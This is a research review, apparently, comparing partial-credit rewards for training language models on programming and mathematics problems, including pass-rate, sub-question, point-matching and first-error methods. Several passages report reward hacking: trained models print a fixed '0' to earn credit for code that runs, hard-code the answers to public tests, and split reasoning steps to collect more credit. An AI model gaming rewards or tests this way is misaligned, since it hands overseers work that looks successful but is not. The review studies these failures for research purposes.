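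Partial credit should help most on problems where the final-answer reward gives no signal, so Li and colleagues also checked which training problems each model could solve by the end of training. Both models solved 2,650 of them at least once and both failed on 774, so they agreed on 97%. The model trained on the pass rate solved 45 of the other 97 problems, and the model trained on the final-answer reward solved the remaining 52.

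Under GRPO, the model rewarded for its pass rate improved faster at first, and then the other model caught up. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while complete solutions are scarce.

They also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The first gave more weight to harder tests, judged by how often three models, including the one being trained, passed them. The trained model solved 40.4% of the problems with one try and 55.3% with sixteen, no better than with the plain pass rate. The second used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and then switched to the final-answer reward. The model then solved 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as with the final-answer reward alone. Switching seems to avoid the small loss from using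 the pass rate throughout, but the early lead still didn't lead to higher scores.

### Where the extra signal went

The pass rate was a dense reward in Li and colleagues' data. Among the groups in which at least two attempts had different pass rates, 77.5% had three or more different rewards, and 47.2% of the individual scores lay between 0 and 1. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass either all of a problem's tests or none, which would make the pass rate nearly the same as the final-answer reward.

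The updates may also have pointed in the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers took an early saved version of the model and found 392 problems where none of its 16 attempts was fully correct but the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could write a program that passed every test. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update from the 16 wrong attempts and measured how much it raised the model's probability of writing DeepSeek-R1's program. On most problems the probability barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, with a reward of 1, the probability rose clearly under either reward.

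That second result is less informative than it looks, because the group then contained a program very similar to the one being measured. The model could also have been moving towards some other correct program. Still, the final-answer reward produces no update when every program in the group is wrong, and the pass rate's update turned out to be little more useful.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test, updating on one attempt at a time. In many of the 20 groups they examined, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled. This agrees with the analysis by Shang and colleagues, in which rewarding a wrong response helps only if it resembles the right one.

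To see why the attempts pulled in different directions, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each wrong program with the correct one. It labelled a program near-correct if the program took the same approach and needed only a small repair, and a wrong approach if the program used a different algorithm, a rule of thumb that fits many tests, or a method too slow for the large inputs. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds of wrong program.

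In 116 of those 318 groups (36.5%), the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best near-correct program. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one near-correct program had a negative one. Training on such a group makes that wrong approach more likely and that near-correct program less likely.

In one of their examples, the task is to build a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. An efficient program multiplies everything before the cell by everything after it, taking remainders along the way. A brute-force program multiplies the whole grid together and divides by each cell in turn. On a large grid the product is so big that the program runs out of time, but it still passes 84% of the tests. Another attempt is closer to the efficient method but passes fewer tests because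 of a logical error.

Suppose the brute-force program receives a reward of 0.84, the near-correct one 0.2, and the other 14 attempts 0.4 each. Their group-normalised advantages are +3.54, −1.79 and −0.13 each. Training then reinforces the brute-force program nearly as strongly as it would a lone correct program.

The figure of 57.4% is probably too high. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, with four different sets of instructions, the share fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%. The criterion behind the figure is also loose, since one attempt slightly above the mean and another slightly below it are enough to meet it. The other figure was more stable, staying between 28.8% and 37.4% for every judge and set of instructions. Still, in the original analysis the best near-correct program did at least as well as the best wrong approach in 202 of the 318 groups. The pass rate usually ranks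 the two sensibly, but it is wrong often enough to waste much of the signal.

### Credit for code that merely runs

The brute-force program at least solves small cases of the problem. Credit that is easier to earn can lead a model to stop trying to solve the problem, as Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) found when they built *Agnostics*, a system for training models to program in less common languages. The system checks only what a program prints, so the same tests work for Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran.

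Their standard reward was 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. In a side experiment on Lua, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran to the end without an error but printed a wrong answer. They trained two models this way and compared them with one trained on the standard reward, counting only fully correct programs.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems (%) | Held-out Codeforces problems (%) |
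|---|---|---|
| All tests only | 23.0 | 24.8 |
| All tests, plus 0.2 for code that runs (first run) | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| All tests, plus 0.2 for code that runs (second run) | 20.2 | 15.6 |

During training, reward from the 0.2 credit grew faster than reward from correct programs. The models often labeled their output a "draft" and wrote code that ignored the problem, for example by printing a fixed "0".

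Suppose an honest attempt has probability p of being correct and probability c of crashing or running out of time. It earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2, so printing "0" earns more whenever c is more than four times p. A model that solves 5% of its problems in an unfamiliar language would earn more by printing "0" if over 20% of its honest attempts crashed or ran out of time.

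The LiveCodeBench gap is within the noise. Two other models trained with the standard reward and the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%, which overlaps with the scores of the partial-credit runs. The Codeforces gap is much larger, but that set has only 105 problems.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried basing the reward only on the public tests, which are the examples shown in the problem statement. The models tended to write the answers to those tests directly into their programs. This was a kind of pass-rate reward, and its failure shows why the tests that earn credit have to stay hidden.

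They also found that a sparse reward can work from a very low starting point. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote a correct Fortran program in 0.09% of its attempts at the training problems. With the final-answer reward alone, and some Fortran advice in the prompt, 6.64% of its attempts during training were correct. Its score on LiveCodeBench problems rose from about 0% to 15%.

### The best evidence in favour

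Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result for test-based credit in *RefineRL*, which trains small models to check and repair their own programs. They compared three rewards using the same model, Qwen3-4B-2507, and the same training data. The linear reward is k/K, where K is the number of tests and k is the number the program passes before its first failure. The squared reward is (k/K)², so a program that passes half the tests before failing gets a quarter of the credit. The pass-or-fail reward is the ordinary final-answer reward.

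The table reports each model's results on 167 LiveCodeBench problems from late 2024 and 175 from early 2025. The first two columns give the percentage solved with a single program, and the last two give the percentage solved when the model could revise its program over up to 16 rounds.

| Reward | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2024, with revision | Early 2025, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
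| Untrained model | 62.7 | 55.2 | 71.3 | 62.1 |
| Pass-or-fail | 64.2 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 | 76.0 | 67.8 |

Without revision, the linear reward beats pass-or-fail by 4.0 and 4.5 points, and squaring it adds about two more. Fu and colleagues give one score per reward and don't show how much it would vary between training runs. The three standard Lua models in *Agnostics* differed by up to 3.1 points, so the gain from squaring could be luck, though the larger gain from partial credit is less likely to be.

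They attribute the squared reward's lead to the smaller credit it gives for passing early, easy tests, which they say discourages shallow tricks. But in a group where every program is wrong, squaring never changes which program ranks highest. In the brute-force example, it raises the top-ranked program's advantage from +3.54 to +3.79. Squaring is more useful in a group that contains a correct program, because it widens the gap between a reward of 0.84 and a reward of 1.

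The linear reward also differs from the plain pass rate because it depends on the order of the tests as well as their number. If the five spring tests run from the shortest rough patch to the longest, the function that ignores friction gets 3/5 as before, but in the reverse order it fails the first test and gets 0.

The Chinese company Xiaomi rewarded code in a similar way when it trained its MiMo model, and *MiMo* (2025) calls the method a test difficulty driven reward. Li and colleagues say the trainer groups tests by difficulty and adds up weighted credit for those a program passes. This shows that such a reward can be part of a working training recipe. But they also say that *MiMo* evaluates the reward only briefly and that key details are not public, so their own version, which gives hard tests more weight, may not match it. They add that two other training systems, PRIME and CURE, also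 reward pass rates without measuring the effect separately.

### Puzzles that no attempt solves

Rewarding pass rates helped most on problems the model never solved at the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which Shang and colleagues cite in favour of starting with partial credit, introduced a set of programming tasks called DELTA to study such problems. One family of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that accept or reject robots according to the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for these puzzles, so no model could have already seen solutions written in it.

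In the main experiment, a program had to accept every robot whose tape contained a certain colour sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 of them in three ways, with 48 puzzles per update and 16 attempts per puzzle.

The model learned nothing when trained with the final-answer reward alone. When the pass rate was the only reward, its average reward rose for about 100 updates and then stalled, and fewer than one attempt in 10,000 was fully correct. The model may get stuck easily on these puzzles because a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is the right answer.

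The third way was to reward the model for its pass rate as a warm-up and then switch to the final-answer reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts were correct. Then the success rate jumped, and the model eventually solved nearly every puzzle. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for a network abruptly mastering a task after a long period of apparent stagnation.

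The warm-up only had to make correct programs common enough that some would earn the final-answer reward. Each update used 768 attempts, so if one in 1,000 were correct, about half of the updates would contain at least one correct program.

The same warm-up failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The pass rate rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Training first on puzzles about matching colour patterns could replace the warm-up, leading the model to master the main family, but training first on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not.

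### Why the results differ

Switching from the pass rate to the final-answer reward partway through training worked for Sun and colleagues but made no difference for Li and colleagues. The models of Li and colleagues already had plenty of successes to learn from. By the end of training, the one trained on final answers had solved 2,702 of its 3,521 problems at least once. A set of mixed difficulty usually includes some easy problems that get learning started, which probably also explains the progress in Fortran. The model failed on all of the Manufactoria puzzles, so it had no successes to start from.

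The puzzles also have more in common with each other than hard contest problems do. A model that learns to detect one colour sequence has learned most of what it needs for the other 741 training puzzles. A hard contest problem often needs its own algorithm, so solving one may not help with the next. Sun and colleagues also point out that training on a large mixed set rarely returns to any single hard problem.

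This doesn't explain the gain in *RefineRL*, whose models also trained on contest problems. But its training data contained many more prompts on which the model was likely to fail. About 44% of the prompts asked the model to improve one of its own programs that had failed at least one test. The groups were also smaller, with 8 attempts instead of 16. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of 8 are all wrong, more than twice the share among groups of 16. Partial credit can help more when more groups are all wrong, and in that experiment the final-answer reward barely improved the model.

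A partly right program may also be a better guide when the model is repairing a failed one, because repairs tend to keep most of the original code. Stopping the count at the first failure could matter too. Li and colleagues did not try that rule, and Fu and colleagues did not try the plain pass rate, so their results can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the data.

### What carries over to scientific code

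Scientific programs usually return numbers, which tests check within a tolerance, so a poor method can easily pass on easy inputs. Suppose the block sticks to the spring and oscillates, and a program has to calculate its position at a given time. The simplest method, Euler's, moves the block forward in small steps, using the speed and acceleration at the start of each step. With one-millisecond steps, the error in the size of the oscillation reaches 5% after about half a second, roughly one full swing. The program passes tests at earlier times and fails nearly all the later ones, so its pass rate depends on how many late times the test writer chose.

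Whether this program deserves credit is also less clear than in a contest. A model judge using Li and colleagues' categories might call it a wrong approach, since a better program would use another algorithm. But with steps a hundred times smaller, it would pass many more tests. The brute-force grid program is also mathematically correct, and a scientist with a small grid could use it as it is. When accuracy matters more than speed, a slow but correct program may deserve much more credit than a contest judge would give it.

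The fixed "0" from *Agnostics* would be a bigger problem. When the rough patch is longer than 20 m, the block never reaches the spring and the correct compression is 0. If two of five tests were such cases, a function that always returns 0 would receive a reward of 0.4. Scientific tests often include limiting cases like this because their answers are simple.

*RL Grokking Recipe* also contains the experiment closest to scientific code. In its bouncing-ball tasks, the model writes a program that simulates objects colliding inside moving or rotating containers and returns their position at a given time. A physics engine supplies the reference values. The untrained model could already solve some of the easiest versions, so Sun and colleagues trained it with the final-answer reward from the start.

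After about 200 updates, the share of correct programs jumped to around 70%. The model could also combine skills it had practised separately, such as handling gravity and a moving container, with success rates of 60% to 70%. Its success rate stayed near zero on unusual cases such as perfectly periodic motion. This experiment shows that a sparse reward can teach numerical simulation when the model starts with a few successes, but it doesn't compare that reward with one based on the share of tests passed.

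Sun and colleagues expect their warm-up to extend to science wherever a program can check steps or compare results with a simulation. This is a conjecture, and their failures on the harder puzzles are a reason for caution. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to Python contest problems and leave open whether it holds for larger software projects.

Tests of separate functions, like those in SciCode, allow partial credit that would reward finished parts of the solution. The contest experiments instead measured the share of inputs on which one whole program works, and a wrong method can pass many of those. If a model writes the first two of three functions correctly, a complete program can use them unchanged, much as attempt B's two energies also appear in attempt A.

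## Does credit for correct intermediate answers help on problems that few attempts solve?

Most tests of credit for correct intermediate answers use competition mathematics and models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On ordinary test sets, this credit usually improves results by zero to four points over rewarding only the final answer. The gains are proportionally larger on problems that the model almost never solves, though the trained model still fails most of the time. Only one experiment separated the effect of the credit from that of the sub-questions that came with it, and it found that the credit accounted for very little of the gain.

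### Sub-questions that end in the original problem

SCRL (Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning), a method from Jiang and colleagues, starts from a hard problem with a worked solution. Before training, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites the solution as four questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. Each question must make sense by itself and have a single numerical answer. The block problem would need only three questions: how much energy the block has at the foot of the ramp, how much it has left after the rough floor, and how far the spring compresses.

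The model sees all the questions at once and answers them in order, in separately marked blocks. A program checks each answer but gives credit only for the unbroken run of correct answers from the start, so results of 1, 1, 0, 1 become 1, 1, 0, 0. (A later section compares this rule with others.) The trainer then normalises the rewards separately at each position:

$$A_i^{(j)} = \frac{R_i^{(j)} - \text{mean}_j}{\sigma_j}$$

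R is the reward of attempt i for question j, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts' rewards for that question. Tokens in block j get the advantage for question j, and tokens outside the blocks get an advantage of zero.

Suppose the model answers the three block questions the way the four attempts in the first section did. The questions ask for energies, so attempt D must now convert its speeds into energies, and the search for stated energies no longer penalises it.

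| Attempt | Credited answers | Advantage of first block | Second block | Third block | Ordinary GRPO, whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +1 | +1 |
| B (loses a factor of 2) | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | +0.58 | −1 | −1 |
| C (forgets friction) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1 | −1 |
| D (correct, uses speeds) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +1 | +1 |

Training now discourages only the faulty line in B. If the group contained just B and C, the second block would get +1 in B and −1 in C, and the third would get 0 in both. The model would learn to account for friction but would learn nothing about the factor of 2.

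The model gets no sub-questions at test time, so in half of each group's attempts it gets only the original problem and trains with ordinary GRPO. The experiments used four attempts with sub-questions and four without for each problem.

Jiang and colleagues prove that sub-questions restore a training signal on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of four attempts contains both right and wrong answers only 0.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a sub-question that it answers correctly half the time. Their theorem shows that the advantage of the sub-questions grows in inverse proportion to the chance of solving the original problem. However, the proof uses only the first sub-question. It shows that the model can learn something from that question, but not that what it learns helps with the last one.

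### Was it the credit or the questions?

The researchers trained three models on 1,024 hard competition problems for 300 updates and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. The scores are average percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Best other method | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.7 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.4 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
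| Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.1 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 38.3 |

SCRL beat GRPO by 4.1 points on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 1.9 on the larger Qwen model and by 0.7 on Llama. Jiang and colleagues then tried variations of the method on the 4-billion-parameter model, scoring each on five of the seven tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the 1,024 problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2 |
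| GRPO on the sub-questions as 4,096 separate problems | 41.7 |
| SCRL with credit for any correct answer, even after a wrong one | 41.9 |
| Sub-questions shown, but reward only for the last answer | 43.9 |
| Full SCRL | 44.2 |

The last two rows matter most for partial credit. Full SCRL gained 3.9 points over GRPO, and showing the model the sub-questions without rewarding its answers to the early ones gained 3.6. The sub-questions contain hints. For example, a question about the energy left after the rough floor reveals that the floor removes energy. Such hints help more attempts reach the right answer, so the ordinary reward has correct attempts to reinforce.

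The remaining 0.3 points could easily be chance. Rewarding only the last answer did better on the AMC, a school competition (54.8 against 52.4), and worse on the 2024 AIME (14.0 against 16.5). Credit for intermediate answers may have mattered more on the two hardest sets, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench, which this comparison doesn't include. Full SCRL's largest gain over GRPO was 8.1 points on AIME 2025, but that set has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to between two and three problems.

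Rewarding every correct answer, regardless of earlier mistakes, led to a score two points lower than rewarding only the last answer.

The quality of the sub-questions had only a small effect. When the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote them instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, the score fell from 44.2 to 43.0, still well above GRPO. Shorter chains scored lower, at 41.8 with two questions and 42.8 with three.

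SCRL also seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while adding few new ones. Jiang and colleagues measured how often at least one of 64 tries was right. Averaged over the three hardest sets, the untrained model succeeded on 40.5% of the problems, GRPO on 36.8% and SCRL on 41.4%. With a single try, the figures were 7.8%, 9.8% and 13.5%. Ordinary training with GRPO therefore reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 64 tries, while SCRL kept it about the same. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2's worked solutions reached 48.6% with 64 tries but only 9.2% with one.

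### Points along a reference solution

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* describes a reward that gives no hints, because the model being trained sees only the original problem. Before training, Gemini 3 Flash lists the intermediate results in a reference solution, usually 6 to 12, and records which depend on which. During training, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads each attempt and marks which of these results it contains.

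Attempt D would lose credit under a plain count because it never states an energy. The method therefore also credits a point once the attempt has reached every later point that depends on it. An attempt that reaches 0.626 m using speeds gets credit for both energies, and a correct final answer earns all the points.

The trainer divides the token allowance into four equal chunks. After each chunk the judge reads everything written so far and counts the points, φ. The chunk earns the increase:

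$$\hat r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$$

If B writes 196 J in the first chunk, 156.8 J in the second, and its wrong answer in the fourth, the chunks earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 points.

This leaves the best policies unchanged. The increases add up to the final count φ, which equals the total number of points, n, if the attempt reaches the final answer and is less than n otherwise. A model that always solves the problem therefore earns n every time, and any other model earns less on average. Always-correct models also earn the highest average final-answer reward.

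Failed attempts keep their points, so the guarantee covers only perfect models. Like other partial credit, this reward can still rank a worse model above a better one when both are imperfect.

The proof assumes that some policy solves the problem every time. No such policy exists if the token limit is too low for a full solution. In that case, the best policy under partial credit is the one that earns the most points, while every policy scores zero under the final-answer reward.

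It also assumes that a right answer earns every earlier point. For the real mathematics problems, Gemini builds the dependency graph and is instructed not to accept a final answer in place of specific derivations. A graph built this way for the block problem might give D one point of three and B two. In most experiments the trainer adds the final-answer reward to the points, which would put D back ahead, but it leaves that reward out on the hardest problems.

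The researchers tested whether language models can write good lists of points. On synthetic problems with known solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered at least 97% of the true points. The researchers report the same figures for the graphs as for the points, to the fourth decimal place, which looks like a copying error. The quality of the graphs is therefore uncertain, although the proof depends on them.

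### Longer problems

The researchers also calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of the update for a chain of n steps, where each step succeeds with probability p once the earlier ones are right. Under the final-answer reward, this ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows as the inverse square of the ratio, p^(−n), so if p is one half, each extra step doubles the number needed. When each chunk gets its own credit, the ratio stays roughly constant as the chain gets longer.

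The test used GSM-Infinite, a program that generates arithmetic word problems of any chosen length. Qwen3-1.7B trained on 400 million tokens under each reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Points, one total per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
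| Points, credited chunk by chunk | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On short problems, the chunk-by-chunk reward did slightly worse than the final-answer reward. But models trained with the chunk-by-chunk reward solved about five times as many problems with 16 operations, and about twice as many with 24. Adding up the credit into a single reward per attempt gave no gain on the longest problems, so it mattered which tokens received the credit.

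The gain also depended on two training choices. When the trainer divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the score at 24 operations fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. When it left out the added final-answer reward, the score was 6.3%, barely above the untrained model. The first drop may have occurred because this division inflates small credits. SCRL keeps the division, but its reward at each separate position is either 0 or 1.

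### Problems the model never solves

The clearest test of the original argument for partial credit used 382 competition problems from the POPE-hard set. Qwen3-4B had failed each problem in all 16 attempts but solved it at least once when shown the first ten paragraphs of a solution. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, within which the untrained model never reached a correct answer. They then tested it with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

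| Training | Solved in one try (%) | Solved in eight tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Final-answer reward | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Judge grades whether each step is correct | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| POPE: part of a solution shown in the prompt | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Points, without credit for skipped ones | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Points, credited only in the reference order | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| Points, with credit for skipped ones | 3.5 | 14.8 |

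The model learned nothing from the final-answer reward, as the theory predicts. Partial credit, the only reward in the last run, raised the success rate about ninefold. Rewarding intermediate results therefore led to more right answers, even though right answers were not rewarded during most of the training. The model still got more than 96% of single attempts wrong.

The researchers name no separate test problems for this experiment, so the model was probably tested on problems it had trained on, where its reward came from their reference solutions. Some of the gain may come from memorizing those solutions. But credit for matching the reference order had almost no effect, which suggests that the model was not just memorizing them.

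When the researchers trained with 8,192 tokens, the full method scored 3.9% in one try and 12.5% in eight. The version without credit for skipped points scored 4.1% and 11.7%. This credit, which the proof depends on, made a clear difference in the other setting but not in this one. The researchers found that the model with the longer token limit tended to guess early and stop reasoning. They suggest that a limit just long enough for the model to finish encourages rushing.

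The benefit of partial credit was less clear on ordinary problems, where some attempts already succeeded. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,287 mathematics problems that it could sometimes solve and compared training with points to GRPO. The model trained with points solved 53.5% of AIME 2025 problems in one try, against 56.0% for GRPO, and 37.9% of problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, against 35.4%.

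### Credit up to the first mistake

SCRL and point matching both need a reference solution. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use a second model to find the first wrong step, and credit only what comes before it. Their method is called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO).

One study examined 3,000 wrong attempts and found that 88% contained at least one correct step. On average, the steps before the first error made up 34% of the attempt. The study then sampled 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, cut every wrong attempt just before its first error, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded.

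Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the openings are valuable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a problem could get up to 1,024 continuations but only 32 original attempts. If the model solved a problem 0.3% of the time from scratch, it would have a 91% chance of failing all 32 attempts but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

In training, the model numbers its steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a small model built to grade mathematical steps, scores each one. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. In a wrong attempt, tokens before the first error get a reward of 0.5 and the rest get 0. In a right attempt, every token gets 1. The trainer subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

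Suppose attempts B and C form their own group and each has three equally long steps. B's tokens earn 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the three steps, averaging 1/3. C's earn 0.5, 0 and 0, averaging 1/6. The group's average is 0.25, so training gives +0.25 to the two correct energies in B and the one in C, and −0.25 to everything from the first error onward. Unlike SCRL, this method discourages the dropped factor of 2 even when no attempt gets that step right.

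If A and D are also in the group, the average rises to 0.625, and B's correct steps get an advantage of −0.125. Liu and colleagues prevent this for their strongest model by raising any negative advantage on the correct opening steps to zero.

The model soon learned to exploit the reward. Anything after a label such as "Step 4" counted as a step, so the model could split a long step containing an error into many short ones, most of them correct, and earn credit for more tokens. The average number of steps rose sharply. Liu and colleagues then withheld credit from the last part of each correct opening, a stretch as long as the question. The number of steps stayed much lower and accuracy improved.

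They trained on problems from MATH, a standard collection of school competition problems, and averaged the scores over eight tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| Final-answer reward | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Average step score mixed with the final answer | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Credit for the share of steps before the first error, one total per attempt | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
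| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over the final-answer reward. The two methods that combined the step grades into a single total per attempt mostly did worse than training without partial credit. This agrees with the results on long GSM-Infinite problems, where credit helped only when it went to the tokens that produced the correct intermediate answers.

VPPO also increased the share of problems the model could solve in many tries, which SCRL barely did. With 128 tries per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 48.6% before training, 53.3% after training with the final-answer reward and 59.9% after VPPO. The extra model added only about 10% to the time per update, but the grades it gives can be wrong. The next section covers how those errors affect training.

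### Extra pay for right answers only

A trainer can avoid rewarding wrong conclusions by giving credit for intermediate answers only when the final answer is correct. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. Their models alternate between private reasoning and short public answers, each stating one finished part of the problem. The training data were logic puzzles and questions that require several facts, both of which include the answers to their parts.

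The intermediate pay applies only if the final answer is right, the format is valid, and the model's accuracy on the current batch has not fallen noticeably below the previous one. Xie and colleagues added these conditions after finding that unconditional credit often gave worse results, because the model put correct parts ahead of a correct whole. They designed three ways to calculate the pay:

- All-or-none pays only if every intermediate answer is correct.
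- Partial credit pays for each correct intermediate answer separately.
- Time-discounted pay gives more for correct answers that come earlier, plus a bonus if all are correct.

The main experiments used the time-discounted version with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The approach improved accuracy by up to 19.3% over models that finish all their reasoning before answering. That figure reflects the combined effect of the new format and the new reward.

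All three versions give intermediate credit only when the final answer is correct, which limits their use on problems that few attempts solve. If every attempt in a group is wrong, none receives intermediate credit. The credit can only rank correct attempts against one another, so it would favour A, which states both energies, over an equally correct attempt D that gives no intermediate answers.

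### Valuing a step by finishing from it

Without reference values or a judge, trainers can estimate the value of a partial solution by having the model finish it many times and taking the share of completions that end correctly. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. In the block problem, a model that can usually handle springs would finish correctly most of the time from "156.8 J left after the floor", but would nearly always fail from C's "196 J left after the floor" unless it noticed the mistake.

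This definition of progress is appealing because it measures what the trainer cares about. No program has to recognise the step, so attempt D would get credit for its speeds. But if a trainer cuts an attempt at five evenly spaced points and samples four completions from each, the completions together are ten times as long as the attempt. With an equal token budget, the model that Singh and colleagues trained this way fell far behind one trained with plain GRPO.

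The estimates are also least useful on the hardest problems. In the five-step problem, where the model gets each step right half the time, its chance of success is 3.1% at the start and 6.3% after a correct first step. If the model samples four completions from that point, there is a 77% chance that all four fail, which would make the step seem worthless. Distinguishing 3.1% from 6.3% with reasonable confidence takes about 360 completions from each point.

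Using completions only to check another measure of progress takes less computation. The point-matching study gave Qwen3-1.7B five different amounts of the reference solution, from none to all, for each of eight hard problems, and sampled eight continuations from each. It then chose the judge's instructions so that the judge's count of points agreed best with the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order, was 0.86 with the chosen instructions and 0.77 with a standard grading prompt. The check took 320 continuations in total, and none were needed during training.

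### From mathematics to science

Two of the methods have been tested on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B-Base, which answered 38.9% of the questions correctly before training on mathematics, 36.9% after training with GRPO and 41.4% after training with SCRL. These percentages fit the 198-question version of the test. If that version was used, the SCRL model answered nine more questions correctly than the GRPO model and five more than the untrained model, and differences of that size could be chance. Xie and colleagues tested their models after training on puzzles and general questions. Neither experiment gave credit for scientific intermediate answers during training, so the results measure whether better reasoning carries over to science, not whether giving credit for an intermediate answer such as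 196 J teaches mechanics.

Training on science problems would first require reference solutions whose intermediate results a program can check. SCRL's single numerical answers suit mechanics better than organic chemistry, where the useful intermediate result may be a molecule and the check would have to compare structures. A physics sub-question also has to state its conventions, because the answer to "What is the block's energy after the rough floor?" depends on where the solver measures height from.

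Under the unbroken-run rule, if the second reference value is wrong, a correct attempt gets no credit for that answer or any later one, including the final answer. With three intermediate references and a 5% chance of error in each, 14% of problems would have at least one wrong reference. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that one badly built sub-question can block credit for the rest.

Many scientific problems also have steps that don't depend on each other. To find a star's luminosity, for example, a solver may need its radius and its surface temperature. If the sub-question about the radius comes first, a wrong radius cancels the credit for a correct temperature. Point matching would still credit the temperature, because it counts correct results in any order.

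VPPO would need a different judge, because the one Liu and colleagues used specialises in mathematics, and they chose its threshold on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with the first error marked. Attempt C leaves out friction but makes no algebra mistakes after that, so a judge that checks only whether each line follows from the last could pass the whole attempt.

Hints might help even more in physics than they did in mathematics, but they might also hide more of what a model cannot do without them. More than half of the wrong olympiad solutions that Xu and colleagues sorted by cause came from misreading the situation or using the wrong law. A sub-question about the energy left after the rough floor supplies both the interpretation and the choice of law. A model could become good at the sub-questions and still treat the floor as smooth when given the block problem alone.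 Only the attempts made without sub-questions, which are half of each group, would reveal this, and on the hardest problems they would all be wrong.

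## What changes when a model has to judge the steps?

Many scientific steps have no reference value. Suppose a biologist counts RNA molecules in two tissue samples to find which genes are more active in one of them. The machine reads 1 million molecules from the first sample and 2 million from the second. A gene with 50 reads in the first sample and 100 in the second looks twice as active in the second, but it makes up 50 reads per million in both. The biologist has to correct for the totals, a step called normalisation, and there are several accepted ways to do it. A program that skips this step still runs and prints a list of genes. To reward a sound choice, a trainer usually needs another language model as judge.

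Judges that grade single steps, which researchers call process reward models, come from mathematics, according to *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford University course report. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers to mathematical word problems. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found that supervision with human-written step labels beat supervision of final answers. Later work mostly tried to do without the human labels. Math-Shepherd (2023) scored a step by finishing the solution from there many times, the method described in the previous section, and PRIME (2025) derived step scores from final results alone. GenPRM (2025) writes an argument and checks it with code before it scores a step. AgentPRM (2025) extends step grading to agents, models that act over many turns by running code or using other tools.

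### The share of a checklist that a judge accepts

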